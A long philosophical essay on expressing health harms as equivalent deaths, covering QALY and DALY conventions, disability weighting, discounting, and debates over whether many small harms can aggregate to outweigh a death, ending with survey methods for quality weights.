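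In *Health Care Rationing and the Badness of Death*, Campbell (2019) shows how changing the available choices can cause problems. In the example, Alex and Ben are newborns with fatal diseases, and a clinic can have only one of three medicines.

| | Medicine X | Medicine Y | Medicine Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex dies at | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Ben dies at | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Y seems better than X, since it gives Alex thirty more years and leaves Ben no worse off. Someone who thinks a young adult's death is much worse than a newborn's should then prefer Z to Y, because Z saves Alex from dying at 30. But X seems better than Z, since it gives Ben 80 years instead of giving Alex 70. These preferences are circular, so Campbell concludes that people should give up the belief that young adults have priority over newborns who would gain twice as many years.

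McMahan accepts the circle in *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* and considers it harmless. He thinks giving a newborn a future is much like creating a new person, and that there is less reason to do it than to save someone who already has a strong interest in living. When the choice is between X and Y, Alex's thirty years are like a new life. But when it is between Y and Z, Alex will reach 30 either way, and dying then would be a serious loss. McMahan thinks there is a strong case for Y when all three medicines are available.

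McMahan's reply may be right, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants a fixed number for each death. If an analyst gives each of the three outcomes a score, the scores can't rank them in a circle. Adding up the badness of the deaths doesn't help either. On McMahan's account, dying at 30 is worse for Alex than dying at birth, so an analyst who tried to minimise the total would choose X over Y and let Alex die as a newborn. McMahan rejects that conclusion because thirty good years are better for Alex than none. A table of values by age can express how bad a given set of deaths is, but a health service that only tried to minimise the total could leave people worse off.

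### Harris and the wish to go on living

John Harris (1987) rejects the idea that a longer future makes a death worse. In *QALYfying the value of life*, he describes seven patients who will all die without treatment. Six of them would gain one year each, and the seventh, George, would gain seven. A QALY calculation favours treating George over the other six, by 7 to 6. Each of the six might prefer seven years to one for themselves, but Harris points out that this doesn't commit any of them to giving up their own year so that George can have seven.

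In *The Value of Life*, Harris (1985) argues that the rest of a person's life is all the time they have, so someone with six months left can value it as much as someone with forty years left. He considers it equally unjust to frustrate either person's wish to live. His one exception is that doctors who can't save everyone may prefer a patient who hasn't yet had a "fair innings" of about 70 years.

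If an analyst accepted this and ignored the exception, they would have to count every death the same. At a fixed 40 QALYs per death, the epidemic would equal 250 deaths, whoever had died. But Harris's argument provides no exchange rate between deaths and illness, so it doesn't support 40 over 10 or 400. Harris also thinks saving lives should usually come before improving them, except where people are in such pain that leaving them to suffer would be cruel.

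Harris admits that some cases are awkward for his argument. Suppose one drug would give 120,000 cancer patients an extra month each, and another would give 1,000 patients ten extra years each. Both add 10,000 years of life. Counting each patient's wish to live equally favours the first drug, but Harris concedes that most people would be strongly inclined to choose the second. He also accepts that a few extra hours or days may not be worth having, though he leaves that judgment to the patient.

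Chappell argues that treating one person's extra year as equal to another's twenty gives far too much weight to the first person's interests. Harris himself quotes Ronald Dworkin's example of a parent with two children, one of whom is dying of a disease that only makes the other uncomfortable. The parent doesn't show equal concern by flipping a coin to decide which child gets the last dose of medicine. Chappell thinks the same reasoning applies to two patients who would both die without treatment but would gain very different amounts from it. Harris could reply that two dying patients may have equally strong wishes at stake, unlike the two children. His position is most convincing when the patients would gain fairly similar amounts of time, and much less so when one would gain a month and the other decades.

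### Disability and double jeopardy

Harris's best-known objection is to weighting years of life by their quality. Suppose that two patients both want to live. The first, an accident victim, would survive with paraplegia, and the second would recover completely but live for only about five years. If the weight for paraplegia is low enough, saving the second patient yields more QALYs. Harris calls this double jeopardy, because the first misfortune leaves someone disabled and the disability then counts against saving their life.

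Someone who would have lived another 40 years in full health loses 40 QALYs by dying, so the epidemic equals 250 such deaths. If a disability lowers the weight to 0.7, the loss falls to 28 QALYs and the epidemic equals 357 deaths. The deaths of 357 people with that disability therefore count the same as the deaths of 250 people without it.

Alan Williams, a health economist and leading advocate of QALYs, replied in the same journal that a particular improvement in health should have equal value whoever gets it. Chappell builds on this by distinguishing a person's worth from how much a particular treatment would help them. On this reading, the 357 and 250 measure the size of the losses, not the worth of the people. Chappell adds that QALYs count only future health. If a treatment restored everyone to full health, disabled patients would gain the most and would get priority. They lose out only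 when the disability would remain after treatment.

That is the situation in Harris's example, so the last point answers only part of the objection. Chappell accepts that such patients are less eligible for life-extending treatment, but blames the world's unfairness rather than the policy. Whether that is enough depends partly on whether the weights are accurate. Plant and colleagues cite a study of elderly Swedes in which 1.8% had conditions with negative quality weights, yet 45% of them described themselves as happy or fairly happy. An analyst using those weights would record the death of a happy person as a gain.

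Giving disabled life a weight of 1 would make every death of a person with 40 years left count as a loss of 40 QALYs, whether or not the person was disabled. But it would also mean that curing paraplegia produces no gain in health and causing it does no harm, so an accident that paralysed a thousand people would equal zero deaths. Chappell points out that nearly everyone thinks preventing and curing disabilities is worthwhile, which is hard to reconcile with refusing to rate any state of health below another.

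An analyst could instead use a weight of 1 when saving a life and 0.7 when valuing a cure. Saving a disabled man with 40 years left would then count as 40 QALYs, and curing him would add 12. The total is 52 QALYs for a life that contains only 40 years of full health. This approach can also lead to circular choices. Suppose a hospital can do one of three things:

- save Tom, who would live 41 years with his disability
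- save Maria, who would live 40 years in full health
- save Tom and cure him, after which he would live 39 years in full health

If the hospital ignores disability when choosing whom to save, it prefers Tom's 41 years with the disability to Maria's 40 years, and Maria's 40 to Tom's 39 healthy years. But Tom would rather have the 39 healthy years, because at a weight of 0.7 the 41 years with the disability are worth only 28.7 healthy years to him. Campbell notes that Beckstead and Ord proved a general result of this kind in 2013 for rules that forbid disability discrimination.

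None of this shows that 0.7 is the right weight, or that a fair health service must maximise QALYs. A service could accept some inconsistency in order to treat patients as equals, and the disability objection has led to laws and alternative measures that limit the role of QALYs in health spending. But an analyst who counts all deaths equally and also treats disability as a loss will get inconsistent totals.

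### How conventions set the figure

Analysts rarely settle these arguments before they calculate. They use a convention, and changing the convention can alter the result as much as changing the moral theory.

Discounting is one example. At 3% a year, a healthy year that lies $t$ years ahead counts as $e^{-0.03t}$ of a healthy year now. Fifty healthy years then come to

$$\frac{1 - e^{-0.03 \times 50}}{0.03} \approx 25.9$$

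The five-week illness is over before discounting makes much difference, so it still causes a loss of about 10,000 QALYs, which now equals 386 deaths at age 30 instead of 200. For long-lasting harms, the number of equivalent deaths changes much less, because discounting shrinks the harm as well as the loss from each death. The earlier example of a thousand people in worse health for forty years, which also equalled 200 deaths, comes to about 5,820 QALYs and 225 deaths with discounting, so it now counts as a much smaller harm than the five-week illness. In *Discounting future health*, Greaves (2019) supports discounting, but doesn't think the rate has to be the same as for money.

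The original DALY combined 3% discounting with age weights. Christopher Murray, director of the burden-of-disease study, and his colleagues multiplied each year of life by $0.1658\,x\,e^{-0.04x}$, where $x$ is the person's age in that year. The weight is zero at birth, rises to about 1.5 at age 25 and falls to about 0.7 by age 70. The table shows the effect for people who would otherwise have lived to 80.

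| Age at death | Years lost | DALYs with 3% discounting | DALYs with discounting and age weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 30.3 | 33.0 |
| 10 | 70 | 29.3 | 37.4 |
| 30 | 50 | 25.9 | 29.6 |
| 70 | 10 | 8.6 | 5.4 |

Plant and colleagues confirm that the early versions of the study, which used both adjustments, treated deaths at age 10 as the worst. When the researchers dropped both adjustments in the 2010 edition, deaths at birth became the worst, and their weight rose from about six times that of a death at 70 to eight times. The age weights had produced something like the curve that gradualists want, but they depended on people's age during each year of life, not on how developed they were when they died. The weights therefore also reduced the value of an old person's remaining years, which McMahan's argument about infants does not justify.

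The choice of life table matters most for deaths in poor countries. In 2021 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy compared several values for the death of a child under five from malaria. The burden-of-disease study assumed that everyone could live to 88, so such a death counted as at least 84 DALYs. A Kenyan life table gave 68, and the values used by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy helps to fund, implied 51. A harm of 10,000 DALYs would therefore equal 119, 147 or 196 child deaths.

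GiveWell asked its staff, its donors and people in the communities it tries to help how they compared deaths at different ages with other benefits. It based its value on a weighted average of the answers, not on a count of years. This made a child's death from malaria 60% worse than an adult's, at about 51 DALYs compared with about 32. Open Philanthropy adopted these values, partly for consistency with GiveWell. It also suspected that the national life table was too optimistic for the children its grants save, who are probably poorer and less healthy than average.

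Plant and colleagues object that GiveWell had published no discussion of why anyone should choose one set of values over another. They show how much the choice can matter by comparing a charity that distributes mosquito nets, which mainly saves young children, with one that provides group therapy for depression. The nets do 1.3 times as much good per dollar as the therapy, or the therapy does 12 times as much as the nets, depending on the account of how bad death is and the level of life satisfaction at which life stops being worth living.

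Greaves suggests that a government facing this disagreement could take a weighted average of the badness that each theory assigns to a death. The result depends on whether it averages the losses or the death counts. Giving equal weight to the three estimates of the loss from a five-year-old's death (65, 21 and 12 years) produces an average of about 32.7 years, so the epidemic equals 306 deaths. Averaging the three corresponding death counts (154, 476 and 833) gives 488. The first method is right for someone who is unsure how bad a death is, because the second gives the most influence to whichever theory assigns the least badness to a child's death.

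## Whether many small harms can add up to a death

To express harms as equivalent deaths, an analyst adds up the QALYs that different people lose and divides the total by the QALYs lost per death. Even if everyone agreed on the QALYs lost per death, the method would still be disputed, because many philosophers deny that small losses to different people can ever add up to something as bad as someone's death.

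In *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?*, Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) give an example that makes the disagreement precise. A very mild ailment begins at age 20 and costs 0.001 QALYs a year, about nine hours of healthy life, until the person dies of something else at 80. Over those 60 years each patient loses 0.06 QALYs, or about 22 days. Someone who dies at 20 instead of living in good health to 80 loses 60 QALYs, so by plain addition one such death equals

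$$\frac{60}{60 \times 0.001} = 1{,}000 \text{ cases of the ailment}$$

The Norwegian Committee on Priority Setting in the Health Sector proposed weighting a QALY three times as heavily for someone with a large health burden as for someone with a small one. With those weights, the death equals 3,000 cases, but under limited aggregation, no number of cases would equal it.

| Rule | Cases of the ailment equal to one death at 20 | Can enough cases of paraplegia outweigh one death? |
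|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation, plain QALYs | 1,000 | Yes |
| Full aggregation, Norwegian weights | 3,000 | Yes |
| Limited aggregation | No number | Yes |
| No aggregation | No number | No |

Giving extra weight to severe illness raises the number of smaller harms needed to equal a death, but if the weight is finite, some number is still enough. Someone who rejects aggregation altogether always helps the person with the most at stake, however many others have slightly less at stake. In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) considers this the least plausible view, because it would mean leaving a billion people to become paralysed to save one life. The serious dispute is therefore between full and limited aggregation. Limited aggregation was the most common view among survey respondents who consistently put the more severe harm first.

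### Paying the same for every QALY

Suppose that curing the ailment costs £600 a person, which is £10,000 per QALY, and that saving the 20-year-old costs £1.8 million, which is £30,000 per QALY. A health service that saves the 20-year-old gains 60 QALYs with money that could have cured 3,000 people and gained 180. Put as premises and a conclusion, the economist's complaint is this:

1. The service pays more per QALY for one treatment than for another.
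2. It could therefore gain more QALYs at no extra cost by moving money to the cheaper treatment, as long as patients are waiting for it.
3. A health service should not leave people with a loss of health that it could have avoided at no extra cost.
4. So it should move the money, even if that means curing minor ailments instead of saving a life.

This argument is hard to resist when both treatments save lives. A service that pays £2 million to prevent one death in one programme, while turning down similar patients who would cost £500,000 each to save, could have prevented four deaths with the same money.

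In the ailment case, it is much less clear that the service left an avoidable loss. Its money saved someone's life. Spending it elsewhere would have given 3,000 people 22 days each, and people dispute whether those days add up to a greater good than one person's life.

One version of the argument doesn't need the sum. In it, 3,000 people aged 20 all have the ailment. One of them is about to develop the fatal illness, but nobody knows who, and their common fund can pay either to save that person or to cure everyone's ailment. In advance, the rescue is worth an expected 60/3,000 = 0.02 QALYs to each person, and the cure is worth about 0.06. Each person could therefore prefer the cure out of self-interest alone, without weighing anyone's death against other people's comfort. Tomlin notes that people often see tax-funded health care as social insurance of this kind, and that on this model it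 should cover minor ailments if it is rational to insure against them.

The insurance argument assumes that people are risk-neutral about life years, but someone who is cautious about losing decades of life might rather insure against the fatal illness. It also assumes that the group doesn't know who will die. Once they know, curing the ailments is no longer in that person's interest, and the others can't justify their choice by saying that everyone stood to gain. The argument supports some rules that people adopt in advance, but it doesn't show that the death and the 3,000 ailments are equally bad once they happen.

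### Small risks of death for convenience

Most people already accept policies under which some die so that many can save a little time. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, builds an argument on this, using the speed limit on American highways:

1. A national limit of 50 miles per hour would save many lives each year, mainly at the cost of convenience.
2. Most people think it isn't wrong to do without such a limit.
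3. There is no morally important difference between accepting those deaths for convenience and accepting one death to spare enough people a minor headache.
4. So people who accept the higher speed limit should also accept that enough headaches can outweigh a death.

Norcross defends consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its outcome, so he accepts the conclusion even where someone has to kill the one person. He examines eight possible differences between the two cases and rejects them all. One is that nobody can identify the victims of a higher speed limit. He replies that a governor who bombed a ruined city to kill its last survivors would act just as wrongly if he didn't know their names.

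Another suggestion is that a lax speed limit only lets people die. Norcross answers with the case of Fred, who is on his way to catch a train to the next town, where many people will have minor headaches for an hour unless he brings them the only cure. He passes a baby drowning in a pond and will miss the train if he stops to save it. Abandoning the baby seems outrageous however many headaches Fred could prevent, even though he would be letting it die rather than killing it.

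A better candidate is that the risks and benefits fall on the same people. A driver who goes faster accepts a tiny extra risk of dying to get home sooner. She can think this worthwhile without believing that other people's convenience outweighs anyone's death. If someone picks her out to die so that others lose their headaches, she faces certain death and gets none of the benefit. No reasonable person would accept that exchange, though nearly everyone accepts small risks for small benefits every day.

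Norcross replies that the victims of traffic include children, pedestrians and people who breathe the exhaust, many of whom never chose the risk or gained from it, and that many adults can reach a shop or a doctor only by road. This is a good objection to the view that consent explains everything. He also says that curing the victim's own headache before killing her wouldn't help. That is true, but it doesn't show that the distribution of risk is unimportant, because losing a headache was never worth certain death to her, while driving faster may be worth a tiny risk.

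Someone could also reject the second premise and conclude that the 50 mph limit is morally required. Norcross warns that the same reasoning would then apply to a limit of 40 or 30, and finally to a ban on private cars. But a ban would deprive people of much more than convenience, so someone could accept the 50 mph limit and still stop well before a ban.

The next year, Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, put the role of risk into the premises:

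1. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
2. It is better that five million people each run that risk than that they each have a moderate headache for 24 hours.
3. If one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.
4. So it is better that one person dies than that five million people have headaches.

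The risk and the headache can be compared well in QALYs. Someone with 50 QALYs ahead who takes a one-in-a-million risk of death loses 0.00005 QALYs on average, or about 26 minutes of healthy life. Many people would give up 26 minutes to avoid a day of headache, and someone who drives to a chemist for painkillers accepts a similar kind of risk.

The best reply is to reject the first premise. Each of the five million people can complain only of a one-in-a-million chance of death, while the one person faces certain death. Tomlin reports that the philosopher Michael Otsuka gives this reply, and refuses to add up many people's complaints about a low risk of death against one person's certainty of serious harm. But about five of the five million will die, and if the risks are independent, there is a better than 99% chance that at least one will. Anyone who gives this reply would therefore accept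 about five deaths to prevent one. That would be a strange rule for a health service, whose preventive work mostly protects people it can't name.

### From a death to a headache by small steps

The spectrum argument, which Norcross also sets out in 1997, avoids risk altogether. It goes through a series of harms, each a little less serious than the one before:

1. One death is less bad than some number of severe mutilations.
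2. Those mutilations are less bad than some larger number of slightly lesser harms, and the same holds at every further step, down through broken ankles and mild sprains to mild headaches.
3. "Less bad than" is transitive. If A is less bad than B, and B is less bad than C, then A is less bad than C.
4. So one death is less bad than some finite number of mild headaches.

Each step seems right by itself. Few people would let a million others break an ankle to spare one person something slightly worse. But the argument shows only that some number of headaches would equal a death, not how large that number is. If each step multiplied the number of people by ten, ten steps would lead to ten billion headaches, more than one for every person alive. Someone can accept the spectrum argument and still think 1,000 cases of the mild ailment are far too few to equal a death.

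One way to resist the argument is to reject one of its steps. Someone who rejects the first step must hold that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe, and Norcross doubts that anyone who thinks about it seriously can believe this. He finds it even less plausible to reject a later step, which compares two harms short of death.

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin instead reject transitivity. Their main case concerns pains within one very long life, and Norcross presents it as three claims. The first is that any pain is better than one that is only slightly milder but lasts twice as long. The second is that a continuous range of pains leads from torture to the discomfort of a hangnail. The third is that mild discomfort throughout a life, however long, would be better than two years of excruciating torture. Starting from two years of torture, 24 steps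 that each make the pain slightly milder and double its length would end in more than 32 million years of hangnail discomfort. If every step makes the life worse, but the hangnail is still better than the torture, then "worse than" is not transitive.

Norcross doesn't trust intuitions about such lives. Two years out of 32 million correspond to 2.6 minutes out of 80 years, and few people would confidently call 2.6 minutes of torture worse than a lifelong hangnail. He also describes a life of tasteless food, tedious work, a lumpy bed, bad company and a permanent hangnail. With enough such miseries, the life would not be worth living. Though it contains nothing like torture, it would then be worse than a long, mostly happy life that includes two years of torture. Minor miseries can therefore add up to outweigh a terrible one, at least when the same person suffers them all.

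Temkin has suggested that the badness of two years' torture might score 7, while a hangnail never scores more than 1 however long it lasts. Norcross shows that this can't work, because each step from the torture to the hangnail makes things worse, so the score must keep rising from 7 and can never fall to 1. Temkin can give up the scores and say that the seriousness of a harm depends on which other harm it is compared with, but then some choices have no best option. Norcross imagines a runaway trolley whose driver must choose between causing one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches. If the death is less bad than the legs, the legs less bad than the headaches, and the headaches less bad than the death, the driver does wrong whatever he chooses.

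Rejecting transitivity would also rule out equivalent deaths as a general measure. As with Campbell's three medicines, no set of scores can rank harms in a circle, so an analyst who agrees with Temkin and Rachels can't give every harm a score in deaths, even a very low one.

A more modest reply does not challenge the transitivity of "worse than". Tomlin points out that most defenders of limited aggregation, unlike Temkin, make a claim about whom to save, not about which outcome is worse, and that nobody should expect "ought to be chosen over" to be transitive. Even a utilitarian can face a cycle when choosing between two candidates at a time. Suppose the public would be most pleased if Ann won a prize, less pleased if Ben did and least pleased if Carl did, but Carl would be devastated to lose to Ann. The best choice may then be Ann over Ben, Ben over Carl, and Carl over Ann. On this reply,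 ten billion headaches might be worse than a death, and rescuers should still prevent the death. A harm could then be "equal to 200 deaths" in badness but not in priority.

### Whether harms to different people sum at all

One person lives through all 32 million years of the hangnail, but the ten billion headaches are spread over ten billion people, so nobody has an experience ten billion times as bad as a headache. John Taurek made this point central to his 1977 article "Should the Numbers Count?", and concluded that numbers alone give no reason to save five strangers instead of one. He would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance.

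*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, a recent manuscript, develops an argument from a posthumous paper by Taurek. Some properties, such as weight, add up across people, but sprinting ability does not. If one person runs 100 metres in 20 seconds and another in 19, their abilities have no sum that can be compared with Usain Bolt's. Curiosity and surprise don't seem to add up either, and both depend on a person's point of view. The moral importance of what happens to someone also depends on their point of view, so perhaps it doesn't add up across people.

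The analogy is suggestive, but it competes with a strong conviction, which the manuscript acknowledges, that a thousand deaths are a disaster on a different scale from one. It also doesn't affect the arithmetic of QALYs. Years of healthy life add up in the same way as weight, so a follower of Taurek can agree that 1,000 people with the ailment lose 60 QALYs between them, while denying that this matters as much as one person losing 60. The narrow reading of an equivalence, as an equal loss of health, therefore survives Taurek's objection, but the claim that the two outcomes are equally bad does not.

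Taurek's proposal to flip a coin strikes most people as a mistake, and philosophers who share his doubts about adding up harms across people have tried to avoid it by comparing claims one person at a time. Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, examines the two main proposals, her own and T. M. Scanlon's. Suppose a rescuer can save either Alice or both Bob and Carol. Scanlon argues that Alice and Bob tie, and that Carol's presence must break the tie because her life would otherwise make no difference to the decision. Kamm argues that Alice's and Bob's claims balance and drop out, which leaves Carol's claim as the reason to save her and Bob. Neither argument requires that two deaths add up to something twice as bad as one.

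*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* raises a problem for both. It seems right to give Alice $1,000 rather than give Carol $900, but also right to give Bob and Carol $900 each rather than give Alice $1,000. Bob has no tie to break, because Alice's claim is slightly stronger than Carol's. If $900 and $1,000 were close enough to balance, there would be no reason to prefer Alice to Carol. The manuscript proposes that one person's stake can justify a decision to only one other person. A rescuer who helps Alice can justify this to Bob by pointing to what Alice had at stake, but can't then give Carol the same justification. Henning's *Numbers without aggregation* starts instead from the idea that everyone affected has a claim to a say in the rescue decision, and also supports saving the greater number without adding up anyone's interests.

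These theories can justify preventing 200 deaths instead of 100. But none of them gives a rate for converting mild ailments into equivalent deaths, because they compare losses one person at a time, and a 60-year loss outweighs a 22-day loss however many people lose 22 days.

### Aggregate Relevant Claims

Limited aggregation keeps the one-to-one comparison for harms that are far apart in severity and allows addition for harms that are close. Scanlon suggested that numbers should count only when the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one, and Kamm's Principle of Irrelevant Utilities similarly excludes some small gains when other people have far more at stake. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned the idea into a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Its five conditions are easiest to follow using the example of the 20-year-old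 and the mild ailment.

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help. The 20-year-old has one, and so does each person with the ailment.
2. Claims compete only when it is impossible to satisfy them together. If the service can afford both treatments, it should provide both.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off they would be without it. The 20-year-old would gain 60 QALYs and would otherwise die young. The others would gain 0.06 each and live to 80 in any case.
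4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough in comparison with the strongest claim competing against it.
5. The decision-maker should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

One proposal for deciding which harms can add up to outweigh a death is to ask what people may permissibly want for themselves. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart 2024) describes Voorhoeve's version, in which a person may not prefer saving their own finger to saving someone else's life, so no number of lost fingers can outweigh a death. It would presumably be just as selfish to spend one's savings on curing a mild ailment while a stranger died for lack of the money. Spending them to avoid paralysis seems forgivable, so on this view enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death.

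Under Voorhoeve's rule, whether a harm is relevant depends on the harm it is weighed against. A mild ailment counts for nothing against a death, whether 1,000 people have it or a billion, but it might count in full against a sprained ankle. The rule therefore conflicts with a common scale, which relies on linking comparisons together. Some number of mild ailments may equal a broken leg, some number of broken legs may equal a case of paraplegia, and some number of those cases may equal a death. Multiplying the three rates gives a number of ailments per death, but under the rule that number has no meaning. Equivalent deaths would make sense for serious injuries and illnesses, but not for every harm that an analyst can give a quality weight.

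The alternative is a fixed threshold, which Luptakova and Voorhoeve also describe. Its defenders think that relieving harms that seriously obstruct a good life always comes before relieving other harms. Among people below the threshold, the number helped and how much each gains count in the ordinary way. A fixed threshold is easier to administer, and the Netherlands has adopted one for health spending, at a burden of 0.1 QALYs a year. But if the threshold is a level of well-being, the tiniest gain to one person just below it takes priority over a gain of any size to any number of people just above it. That is hard to believe when the two groups are almost equally badly off. Voorhoeve's rule avoids this result because it compares people's claims with each other instead of with a threshold.

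### Groups with mixed claims

Most examples in this debate compare two groups, each made up of people with identical claims. Tomlin asks what happens when people in the same group have different amounts at stake, as they nearly always do. In his cases, a severe impairment is relevant to death and a mild impairment is relevant to a severe one, but a mild impairment is not relevant to death. Ten severe impairments outweigh one death, and ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment.

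Suppose a lifeboat crew can save either 100 people from mild impairment or ten from severe impairment, and heads for the 100. The crew then learns that one of the 100 is dying. If a claim counts only when it is relevant to the strongest claim anywhere in the situation, the crew must now save the ten instead, because the threatened death makes the mild impairments irrelevant and the ten severe impairments outweigh one death. This rule therefore makes a group less worth saving when one of its members is in mortal danger.

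The fourth condition refers to the strongest *competing* claim, so perhaps a claim needs to be relevant only to those on the other side. Tomlin has a counterexample to this as well. In it, ten severe impairments only just outweigh one death, so the rescuer should save the ten. Then one person with a mild impairment joins the dying person's side, and a billion people with the same impairment join the other side. The single mild impairment counts because it competes with severe ones, and it may tip the balance, while the billion don't count because they compete with a death. If it does tip the balance, the rescuer should switch sides because of one extra person and ignore a billion with identical claims. Tomlin had been prepared to accept limited aggregation but gave it up in this form because of such cases, although he still found it hard to believe that headaches could outweigh a life.

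*Always Aggregate* (Horton 2018) poses a related dilemma. Hart restates it with his own cases, in which lost fingers are irrelevant to a death but relevant to paraplegia, and four lost limbs exactly match a death.

| Choice | One side | Other side | Side to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 death | 5 lost limbs | The limbs |
| Separate | 100 cases of paraplegia | 1,000 lost fingers | The fingers |
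| Combined | 1 death and 100 cases of paraplegia | 5 lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers | In dispute |

One death takes priority over 1,000 lost fingers when nothing else is at stake. If the limbs and fingers also win when the choices are combined, then adding 100 cases of paraplegia to the side with the death, and only five lost limbs to the side with the fingers, oddly switches the decision to the fingers. If the death and the paraplegia win instead, two groups that each lost separately win together.

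Hart agrees that the switch to the fingers would be devastating for any theory that required it, but thinks the other result is acceptable. His rule, Match by Closeness, pairs each claim with the most similar relevant claim on the other side. It matches the five lost limbs with five cases of paraplegia, not with the death. That leaves nothing to outweigh the death, so the fingers remain irrelevant and the rescuer saves the dying person and the people with paraplegia. Hart compares this to football, where a team can win even if each of its players is weaker than their opposite number. The same rule would deal with Tomlin's billion, since the single mild impairment on the dying person's side would cancel one of the billion's impairments.

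Horton objects that the right choice could then depend on the length of the rescuer's arms. A rescuer who can reach both pairs of buttons at once would face the combined choice, while one who can't would face two separate choices. Hart answers that reach doesn't matter, because the decisions are separate unless pressing a button in one pair makes a button in the other pair unavailable.

This answer is reasonable for a rescuer but awkward for anyone compiling official figures. In Hart's illustration, the groups are hospital wards, and when administrators merge the wards, the priorities reverse even though the patients haven't changed. Anyone reporting a figure for equivalent deaths would need to say which decisions belonged together.

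Public budgets raise another difficulty for Voorhoeve's rule. Tomlin imagines a hospital trust with $1 million, two dying patients whose operations cost $500,000 each, and a billion people who each need a headache pill costing a tenth of a cent. The trust can't help everybody, but it can help any two of these people, so no two individual claims compete in Voorhoeve's sense and the rule doesn't apply. Extending the rule to cover such cases creates a further problem. Suppose the trust has one dying patient, whom it can save cheaply, and must then choose between treating a few severe impairments that are very expensive to treat and a great many mild ones that cost little. If the dying patient's claim makes the mild impairments irrelevant, the trust must spend the rest of its money on the severe ones because of a claim it has already met.

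A trust could avoid that by meeting the strongest claim first and then starting again with the remaining money. It would also have to decide whether to consider ailments separately, since a lifetime of untreated minor ailments might be relevant to a death even if no single one is.

### Risk and repeated decisions

In the limited-aggregation cases so far, everyone has known what would happen. Lazar points out in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* that real decision-makers never have perfect information, so a rule that no number of headaches outweighs a life is hard to follow.

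Suppose a doctor sees ten million patients in turn. Each has a migraine and an unrelated one-in-a-million risk of dying, and the doctor can treat only one of the two. Each patient would rather have the migraine treated, and it seems right for the doctor to do so. By the end the doctor has relieved ten million migraines and allowed about ten deaths. Yet in a single choice between preventing ten deaths and relieving ten million migraines, limited aggregation would require the doctor to prevent the deaths.

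Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues from risk that no adequate view of this kind is possible. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that similar arguments work when all the outcomes are certain, so risk isn't the source of the problem. According to Wu, such views conflict with certain principles about how decisions at different times should fit together, and those principles also conflict with other common intuitions, including that people may sometimes favour their own interests. If Wu is right, the doctor's sequence of decisions is a puzzle for almost everybody and gives no special reason to accept full aggregation.

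A defender of limited aggregation must also say how strong a person's claim against a small risk is. If its strength depends on the risk each person faces beforehand, the doctor may treat every migraine, even though ten or so deaths are practically certain to follow. If it depends on what eventually happens to somebody, the deaths count in full, but Steuwer argues in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues* that a precise version of this approach faces a dilemma of its own. The choice makes a large difference to any policy that spreads a small danger over millions of people, because the policy involves only trivial claims on the first view but several deaths on the second.

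*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* raises a simpler problem for limited aggregation. A stagehand collapses just before an opera, and helping him will delay the show by a few minutes for an audience larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly everyone would help him. Now suppose that nobody has collapsed and a careless stage manager causes the same delay. If the audience's small harms add up, the delay is a moral catastrophe, which would mean that intuitions about large numbers are so unreliable that the verdict about the stagehand is suspect too. If the delay is still only a nuisance, then small harms don't seem to add up even when there is no greater harm to make them irrelevant.

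Defenders of limited aggregation can decline to say how much the delay in the careless manager's theatre matters, because their theory is usually about whom to help, and nobody there has to choose. According to the manuscript, it is baffling that a delay should have no importance of its own until someone specifies the alternative. But a theory can guide rescues without settling how much a delay matters in itself. A statement that an illness equals 200 deaths does need that kind of answer, because it gives the size of a harm without mentioning any choice.

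## Surveys that set the quality weights

The 0.1 drop in quality of life in the epidemic that equalled 200 deaths was an invented figure. For a real illness, researchers ask people to imagine having it and to make a choice, then calculate the weight from their answers. Most of these people have never had the illness. The details of the survey matter a great deal, because the number of equivalent deaths doubles if the answers give a drop of 0.2 instead of 0.1.

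### Four ways to ask

In a time trade-off interview, the respondent sees two possible lives drawn as bars on a screen. In the standard wording, which *Introducing the composite time trade-off* sets out, Life A is ten years in full health followed by death, and Life B is ten years with certain health problems followed by death. The interviewer varies the length of Life A until the respondent finds the two equally good. Some surveys use the respondent's own life expectancy instead of ten years. One choice in *Health-related quality of life associated with daytime and nocturnal hypoglycaemic events* was between 27 years in full health and 30 years with diabetes and an episode of low blood sugar every month. For someone who can't decide between them, the weight $q$ for the diabetes is

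$$q = \frac{27}{30} = 0.9$$

The standard gamble uses risk instead of lost time. Suppose a man with severe arthritis can stay as he is or take a treatment that will either cure him or kill him at once. He would accept a 5% risk of death and refuse a 20% risk, and at 12% he can't decide. The gamble is then worth 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 0 = 0.88, so that is the weight for his arthritis. This method is the closest to expected utility theory, but many people find probabilities hard to think about, and the time trade-off began as a way to avoid this problem. The gamble also mixes people's attitudes to illness with their attitudes to risk. A man who hates his arthritis but is terrified of dying from the treatment will accept only a small risk, and will seem to have a mild condition.

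A visual rating scale is much quicker. The respondent marks each state of health on a line, usually from 0 for the worst health they can imagine to 100 for the best. To get a quality weight, the researcher also needs a mark for being dead:

$$q = \frac{\text{rating of the state} - \text{rating of dead}}{\text{rating of full health} - \text{rating of dead}}$$

If someone rates an illness at 60, being dead at 20 and full health at 100, the weight is (60 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 0.5. In many studies, respondents are never asked to rate being dead. *Use of the visual analogue scale for health state valuation* (Åström, Thet Lwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 308 articles and found that the most common endpoints, used in 38%, were the worst and best imaginable health. Only 16% used a scale from dead at 0 to perfect health at 100. The most common criticism in the articles was that respondents give nothing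 up when they mark a line, so their marks may not show what they would sacrifice to avoid an illness.

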